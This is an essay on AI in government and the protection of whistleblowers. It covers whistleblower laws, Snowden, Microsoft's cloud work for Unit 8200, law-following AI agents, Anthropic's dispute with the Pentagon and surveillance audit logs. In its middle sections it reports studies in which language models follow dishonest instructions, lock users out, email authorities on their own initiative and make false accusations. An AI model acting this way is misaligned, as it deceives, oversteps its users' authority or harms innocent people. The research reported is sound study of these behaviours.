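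In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote in support of the bill to the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to also protect whistleblowers who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

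### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers safety risks from developers' models but very little state use of AI. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. They can report violations of the act or dangers from catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed whom the act protects.

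The engineer who found the journalists' calls could not use SB 53, because spying on reporters is not a catastrophic risk under that law. California's general whistleblower law would serve her better, since it protects reports to a government agency about any violation of state or federal law.

Congress may also replace part of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to the office of its co-author, Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

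European law covers more of what governments do. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the act, starting in August 2026. The act binds public authorities as well as companies, and bans some practices. An engineer could therefore report a police force that used her company's model to predict, from personality traits alone, who would commit a crime.

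She might even be able to tell a newspaper. The directive protects public disclosure if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. It also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to think that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. But the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

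### A duty to report

All these laws allow an engineer to report an abuse but don't require her to. A duty to report might make reporting easier, because a company that must disclose certain facts can't easily accuse an employee of disloyalty for finding them.

American contractors already have such a duty for fraud. Since December 2008, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, has required them to disclose certain crimes connected with a contract, such as fraud and bribery, and violations of the law against false claims for payment. The contractor must write to the agency's inspector general once it has "credible evidence" that an employee, agent or subcontractor was responsible. This clause appears in larger contracts, but the government can bar a contractor of any size from future work if a senior manager knowingly fails to disclose such evidence in time.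 Before 2008, the government invited companies to come forward voluntarily, and the Justice Department complained that few did.

The fraud rule protects the government from its contractors. Legislators could also protect the public by requiring suppliers to disclose credible evidence that an agency is using their AI unlawfully. Suppliers would have to report to Congress as well as the inspector general, since the agency would be the suspected wrongdoer. The Pentagon already requires its own intelligence staff to report intelligence activities that may be unlawful.

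Under such a rule, the engineer would report her findings to the company's compliance office, which would have to investigate and decide whether the evidence was credible. If the company kept quiet, its files would show who had made that choice. Jordan's written advice on Robodebt became valuable for a similar reason.

One objection is that companies would report too much. Suppose a supplier checks 10,000 government projects a year, of which ten are unlawful. If its staff recognise nine of the ten but mistakenly flag 1 per cent of the lawful projects, they will send Congress nine correct reports and about 100 mistaken ones. American banks, casinos, money transmitters and other financial businesses must report suspicious transactions, and they filed more than four million reports in 2023. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavier fines for failing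 to report can leave investigators with less useful information, because banks protect themselves by reporting nearly everything.

The contractor rule reduces this risk by requiring a report only when a company has credible evidence, which gives the company time to look into a suspicion first. Legislators could also limit the duty to a few grave abuses, such as surveillance without a required court order. A narrow duty would catch fewer wrongs, but it would produce few enough reports for a committee of legislators to read.

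Secrecy is a harder problem because a company doing classified work could report only to people cleared to know about the programme, and they may already have approved it. A duty to report what the company knows also gives it a reason to know less. A supplier could install its model on the agency's own computers, give up access to the usage records, and truthfully say it had nothing to report. To prevent this, the law would have to require suppliers to keep some ability to see how agencies use their systems, and agencies would object that this exposes their operations.

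A reporting duty could also fall on the wrong people. If every engineer faced prosecution for failing to report, a company could blame a junior employee who had opened a log, while the managers who dealt with the agency claimed ignorance. The contractor rule avoids most of this by placing the duty on the company and tying the risk of exclusion to a failure to report by its senior managers. An AI rule could do the same, and treat a junior engineer as having done her part once she has told the compliance office in writing.

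### What Snowden could see and whom he could tell

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the NSA, and his technical jobs gave him access to documents about programmes he did not work on. In June 2013 journalists used the files he had copied to reveal that a secret court had ordered the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

Snowden had a lawful channel for reporting his concerns. Under a 1998 act, intelligence staff and contractors could take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains. But the act did not protect them from reprisals. Congress added that protection only in 2014, in section 3234, and extended it to contractors' staff in 2018. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA said it had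 found only one relevant email from him, in which he asked about legal authorities.

Snowden would probably have changed little by using the reporting channel. Judges of the secret court had repeatedly approved the collection of phone records, and the intelligence committees knew about it, so he would have been reporting the programme to people who considered it lawful. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. The plaintiffs could bring that case partly because the published order showed that their telephone company was handing over records. Months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it was likely to affect them.

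That is a strong argument for protecting some disclosures to the press, but Snowden's case also shows why governments resist such protection. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that many concerned military and intelligence programmes. A rule like the European one could protect someone who published the Verizon order without protecting the removal of the other documents. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

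In response, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a conference in August 2013 that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 per cent and have machines do more of their work. Alexander wanted to make the network more secure, and fewer administrators would also mean fewer opportunities for spies. But the cut would remove technical staff who could expose something unlawful. If each of 1,000 administrators independently had a one in a thousand chance of exposing an abuse, cutting them to 100 would reduce the chance that any of them did from 63 to 10 per cent.

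### What Microsoft could see

Snowden was unusual among the many people with similar access in disclosing what he saw. Engineers elsewhere have stayed silent, including some who knew of faults in the British Post Office's accounting software. Suppliers' engineers may also see much less than Snowden did.

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had been running since 2022. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. One of them said Microsoft's staff were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but could easily guess when the unit asked for more space for audio.

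Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith cited the company's policy against helping with mass surveillance of civilians.

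Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records but, because of its privacy commitments, not the customer's content. He credited *The Guardian* with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The intelligence officers who spoke to the reporters knew whose voices were on the recordings. An engineer with Microsoft's business records could have seen that a military unit was storing enormous quantities of data, but not whose voices had been recorded.

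A duty to disclose credible evidence might not have applied to records like these, unless it also required the company to ask what the storage was for. The American contractor statutes would not have helped Microsoft's staff either, since the customer was a foreign ministry and some of the staff went to the press. Microsoft also dismissed several employees who had protested against its Israeli contracts, citing their disruption of company events and occupation of Smith's office.

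Microsoft's decision did not end the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

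## Whether AI systems and their suppliers can refuse and report

An engineer at a supplier may see only how much storage a government customer uses, while the AI system she maintains processes every file. Some researchers therefore want developers to build refusal, and sometimes reporting, into the system.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because robots don't fear for their lives or want to avenge dead comrades. The US Army funded the work described in the report.

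His design included an *ethical governor*, a program that checks every attack the robot's other software proposes. It allows an attack only if the robot's orders require it and no rule forbids it. In a later simulation based on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor stopped an uncrewed aircraft from firing on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery.

Arkin also thought that robots serving beside soldiers could watch for war crimes and report them, and that soldiers might behave better if they knew this. Another witness could help because soldiers may not report each other. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

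But Arkin's governor could enforce only rules that programmers had coded, using facts that the robot could establish. Programmers can give a simulated robot the location of a cemetery, but a robot in a real village has to tell fighters from mourners. Arkin also let a human operator override the governor, so a commander could still use the robot to commit a crime.

### Agents that put the law before their orders

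Language models need less of this translation because they can work from statutes written in ordinary language. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues base their proposal for law-following AI in government on this ability. They contrast such AI with *AI henchmen*, agents that would break the law whenever that helped their principal.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical from one of Justice Sotomayor's dissents, in which a president orders navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, so an AI henchman would not have that reason to refuse. The paper also describes a less visible abuse, in which AI agents at the tax service pick the president's opponents for audits and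 leave no record of a conscious decision to target them.

At present the law imposes duties only on persons, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan liken telling an AI system to obey the law to telling a cow to obey it. They propose making AI agents *legal actors*, which have duties but no rights. They don't expect agents to obey every law, but they consider it essential that agents obey the parts of constitutional and criminal law that protect political institutions and people's basic interests. They feel most strongly about agents that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and imprisonment. Benefit payments are not on that list, so the requirement might not cover the minister's software, just as the software might not need congressional approval.

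Congress could refuse to fund AI agents unless the government first proved, by a specified test, that they followed the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that punishing violations afterward works less well against governments than against private companies, because officials have legal immunities and may expect pardons.

Basing an AI agent's refusals on the law also answers part of the democratic objection to resistance by officials, because an agent that followed its developer's ethics instead might obstruct an elected government's lawful policies.

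### Contested law and official opinions

An AI agent could judge an order by predicting what a court would decide. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent chance that a court would find the order unlawful. It would obey if its designers had told it to refuse only above 50 per cent, but refuse if they had set the threshold at 20 per cent. A lower threshold would stop more abuses but also block more lawful work.

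O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that AI agents should obey every law perfectly, since people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Designers would also have to choose whether an agent reads a statute literally or according to its purpose. The agent could consult human lawyers in hard cases, but doing so every time would make it much slower.

The lawyers may approve an abuse. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not break the law against torture. Another opinion issued the same day defined torture so narrowly that Goldsmith withdrew it when he ran the office in 2004. An AI agent that accepted the office's opinions would have seen no reason to refuse to help with the waterboarding.

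In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's opinions on the law as controlling. A president would probably expect AI agents to do the same. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that requiring AI agents to follow the law might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments that it would not.

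An official can also mislead an agent by controlling the information it receives. The minister could call his list an eligibility review, or give one name to each of 6,000 agents so that none could detect a pattern. And a law-following agent would analyse location records that an agency had bought legally.

### Refusals that an owner can remove

Armed forces have a practical reason to reject weapons that may disobey. If a model wrongly refuses to help intercept a missile, people may die, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake. A commander can question a hesitant officer or give the job to another, which is quicker than retraining a model. An enemy who learned which situations caused refusals could try to create those situations. These arguments are much weaker when the order is to arrest protesters or stop paying pensions.

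Even a government that wanted law-following agents might not know whether it had them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase turns off its constraints. Designing AI systems that reliably obey any set of rules written in ordinary language is still difficult.

Whoever controls a model can weaken its refusals by retraining it, or can replace it with another model. The engineers asked to do this could still decline, but a president needs only a few of them and can choose them carefully. Congress could make retraining harder to hide by requiring independent testing of a system after every significant change.

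### Machines that comply with dishonest instructions

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues compared human and machine obedience in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which *Nature* published in 2025. In their main task, a person rolls a die and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. In some of the experiments, participants wrote instructions for another person or a language model to report for them. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. The researchers found a similar difference in a second task, declaring income for tax.

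People also cheated more when they could get a machine to do it without asking outright. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than about 16 per cent chose complete honesty. A minister who set software the goal of "reducing payments to doubtful claimants" would feel similarly distant from the result.

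The researchers then tried warning the models. General appeals to honesty did little. An explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating worked best, especially when it appeared in the user's instructions. But in a government, the person who writes the instructions may be the one who wants the abuse.

These experiments involved small sums, and companies have since replaced the models. A model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help shoot protesters. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that software will refuse as often as the people it replaces, unless developers train it to.

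### Models that report without being asked

In May 2025 Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 4 in a system card, a document describing a new model's behaviour and risks. Testers placed the model in invented organisations where people were doing something seriously wrong, gave it tools such as email, and told it to act boldly. It frequently locked users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities. In one test it emailed the American drug regulator about falsified clinical trial data.

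*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct. How often the models reported it varied widely between model families. They reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or the instructions set out a detailed workflow. An agency could therefore reduce reporting by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model.

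Models also raised false alarms. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models, in October 2025, it said that models sometimes tried to report a company for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspected that the models were responding to the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than to actual harm. A model that handled 10 million conversations a day and wrongly reported only one in 100,000 would still send the authorities 100 false accusations daily.

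### What developers' rules permit

The rules that AI companies publish for their models are firmer about refusing than about reporting. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still check the power, and whether those involved act openly.

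For now, Anthropic tells Claude not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. It accepts that such reports could be justified in principle, but thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for receiving them. A 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* likewise tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

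A model that followed either set of rules might refuse the minister's order, but people outside the office would hear about it only if a person told them, and the minister could try another model. An agency could authorise its models to alert an inspector general, which would remove Anthropic's objection that the reporting was unauthorised. But an agency planning an abuse would not want to do this, so legislators would have to require it. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company makes separate ones for national security customers.

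### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse on its model's behalf by limiting how customers may use it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

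These limits existed only in the contract. After delivery, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, change the model, or shut it down. If officials had broken the terms, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or for weapons that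 operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the Pentagon uses Claude than about the uses themselves.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that none of them would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

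Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic.

Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He added that law and policy already reflected both principles, so the Pentagon may have conceded little. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater".

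### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

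In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Lin wrote that the government was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these broader penalties. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

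On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates how a model functions when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this manipulation a "certainty", though he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malice.

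The majority relied partly on real refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the judges thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused during a military operation. The agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem once it knew.

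The Pentagon also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The evidence before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's competence, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Colonel Kim's questions about the helicopters delayed a coup attempt, but a supplier that asks similar questions may now worry that officials will treat them as evidence of disloyalty.

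The appeals court's reasoning could make law-following AI harder to sell to the Pentagon, because a developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders also deliberately changes how the model functions. A later court might treat that developer differently from Anthropic, because Anthropic restricted uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. Congress could settle the question by requiring law-following agents by statute.

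The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

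### Contract terms that restrict refusal

Hegseth's January memorandum requires any-lawful-use clauses in contracts. These clauses don't plainly forbid a model from refusing an unlawful order, since they cover only lawful uses. But if the customer decides what is lawful, a supplier whose model refuses may be breaking the contract.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, went further in a draft clause in March 2026. The clause would have required suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and it would have barred their systems from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. It would have left room for refusals that the law requires, but it would not have protected a supplier who objected to tracking journalists with data that an agency had legally bought.

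Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's demand. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This is a reasonable objection to a company that might withdraw its help during a battle, but it is weaker against limits stated in the contract before delivery, because the Pentagon can then plan around them or buy something else.

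### When rivals will serve

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. If nine companies could do a job and each would independently refuse it with probability 0.7, the chance that all nine refused would be 4 per cent. With two capable companies it would be 49 per cent. One company's refusal is therefore unlikely to stop a use of AI unless its product is hard to replace or its rivals refuse too.

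Anthropic's rivals might also refuse if their staff pressed them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. But the rivals' managers can also see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. The company lost its Pentagon contracts, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on its models for government work may have to report that use or stop it.

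Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its models were unusually capable. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April officials discussed how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Refusal by the supplier with the best model can set a government back, but the supplier's advantage may last only until a rival catches up.

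The refusal was also a kind of disclosure. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use became public, its spokesman had to state a position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the lawsuits put emails between Amodei and a senior official on the record. None of this could have exposed an unlawful act, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

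## Whether audit logs can replace human witnesses

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, but the Pentagon's own computers could have recorded it. A log keeps recording when staff are too frightened to talk, and it can cover more actions than people could remember. Some officials and engineers therefore hope that logs can replace the human witnesses removed by automation.

### What a log contains

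A typical entry gives the time, the account, the action, the record affected and whether the action succeeded. Some systems also make the user type a reason. In the benefits office, one entry might show that a particular official's account stopped payment number 4,117 at 14:03 on Tuesday.

Designers can make a log *tamper-evident*, so that later changes show. A hash function turns any text into a short string, called its hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different hash. If every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering entry 4,117 means its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 4,118. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked records of this kind in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). Their company later printed a hash every week in the classified advertisements of The New York Times, so anyone with an old newspaper could check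 that nobody had rewritten the records since. A government department could similarly send each day's final hash to a court.

Arranging the hashes in a tree makes checking an entry less work. An auditor needs about 13 hashes to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 6,000, because each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, and 13 levels are enough for 6,000. A claimant could check the entry about herself without seeing anybody else's file.

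These methods show that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them, but not that the entries were correct or that the system recorded everything.

A log also leaves out much of what a witness knows. Stopping a dead man's pension and stopping a political opponent's pension produce the same entry unless the log has a field for reasons, and that field contains only what the user typed. An auditor who sees 6,000 payments end on one day may need a list of party members to recognise the pattern, and would not learn from the log that the minister's lawyer had warned him.

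Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had the legal authority to give it that permission.

### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, Senator Grassley asked the NSA how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that it had confirmed 12 cases since the start of 2003. In at least eight, the employee had looked up a spouse, partner or former partner.

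| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The employee admitted it | 4 | From less than a year to seven years |
| A polygraph examination | 1 | Not given |
| An audit or a review of logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| A colleague reported it | 1 | About five years after it began |
| The letter doesn't make this clear | 2 | Not clear |

Five of the 12 cases came to light through confessions, if the polygraph case counts as one. The Center for Public Integrity attributed only two discoveries to an audit or other internal check, but the letter mentions an audit or log review in four cases.

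Log reviewers could catch misuse quickly. On his first day with access, one serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another employee searched for his girlfriend's telephone number in 2004, but the NSA learned of it only in 2011, when he admitted it shortly before a polygraph test. The earliest discovery by audit on the list dates from 2005, so the agency may have become better at checking.

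The list omits misuse that nobody discovered, so it can't be used to work out what share the audits caught. All 12 people on it were acting for themselves, not carrying out a superior's unlawful order, so the agency had good reason to catch them. A court had approved the collection of telephone records that Snowden exposed, so an auditor who checked the program against the rules would have had nothing to report.

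Discovery did not always lead to punishment either. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions.

### FBI searches for Americans

Reviewers at the Department of Justice used search records to uncover a much larger problem at the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff can search it by an American's name, but only to find foreign intelligence and only if specific facts suggest that the search will find some.

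*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) reports that from about 2016 Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of FBI searches that broke these rules. Staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Staff could run thousands of searches with one command, so one mistaken judgement could affect thousands of people.

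At first the FBI did not make its staff write down why they were searching for an American, though the CIA and the NSA did. In 2018 the secret court that supervises this surveillance found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and criticised the lack of written reasons. The FBI then gave its staff a menu of ready-made justifications. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI began to require staff to explain their searches in their own words.

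Even a complete list of searches would have misled a reader about what the staff knew. Until mid-2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that many of those who broke the rules did not know they were searching it. Staff also mislabelled more than 60,000 searches in 2021, in over 90 per cent of cases by failing to mark the subject as an American.

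Later reforms reduced the FBI's searches for Americans from about 853,000 in the year to November 2020 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The FBI made users opt in, required lawyers to approve large batches of searches, and introduced penalties. Employees had begun to talk of "FISA jail", and some officials told the inspector general that staff might now be avoiding searches they ought to run.

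By 2026 the official figures looked excellent. The inspector general had put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports. A government fact sheet from March 2026, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gave 98.9 per cent. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that the figure was over 99 per cent, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

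The fact sheet's percentage covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans, and the FBI missed some. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Wired, describes a filter that let staff select people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had not properly counted searches made with the filter. The FBI switched it off in March and restored it after making changes.

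On 17 March 2026 the court reportedly objected to such filters more generally, because analysts could use them to access Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The government published its fact sheet eight days later. The law required it to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but in late October two Democratic senators complained that it had released neither. The public account of the ruling therefore comes from journalists and members of Congress.

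Such gaps can make a compliance rate meaningless. Suppose the FBI counts 5,000 searches and 98.9 per cent of them are lawful. If staff also made 5,000 uncounted, unlawful searches through a filter, the true rate would be about 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the government knows the real ones.

The Justice Department's reviewers found so much because they did not work for the FBI and had to report violations to the court. A 2024 law required the department to audit, within 180 days, every recorded search for an American. The FBI's own audit office was much weaker. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies, and the FBI then abolished the post of the official who led the office. In 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), by then down to one member,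 still judged that the FBI's auditing had become more thorough.

GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, examined the FBI's *assessments*, preliminary inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI depends on its staff to report their own violations in these inquiries. It acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounts violations, but it had not looked into whether other tools could find them.

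People outside the government learn even less. Wyden (2026) says in *Wyden: Reforms to stop spying on Americans* that searches in sensitive categories, such as journalists and political organisations, more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI refused to explain why. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued in 2024 for records of violations. Tuccille (2026) reports in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* that the FBI had found 39,650 pages that might be relevant and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026.

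Section 702 itself lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the court's yearly approval outlasts the statute, and Laperruque (2026), in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, quotes the clause that keeps existing orders in force. The present approval runs until March 2027. In April the House passed a renewal that would have had the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review every FBI search for an American each month, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In late November senators still disagreed about whether Congress could renew the law that year, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

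### Police searches of licence-plate cameras

Journalists got hold of some police logs much faster. Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of cameras that record passing vehicles' licence plates, and police forces can search one another's cameras. When an officer searches nationwide, the search appears in the log of every force whose cameras it covers. A small town's log can therefore contain searches by police across the country, along with the reasons officers typed for them.

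Researchers used a public records request to obtain such a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. In May 2025 Jason Koebler and Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media reported that it contained more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal agencies or that were possibly connected to immigration. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Illinois restricts the use of such data for immigration enforcement, and its secretary of state began an investigation.

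Two days later the same reporters described a search that a sheriff's office in Texas had made on 9 May, 20 days before the article. An officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving a reason that included the words "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published police documents showing that his office had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The log had alerted reporters to the search, but they needed other documents to learn what it was for.

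The forces that made these searches had little reason to expose them. The public found out because hundreds of other forces held copies of the logs, and some of those forces were in states with strong public records laws.

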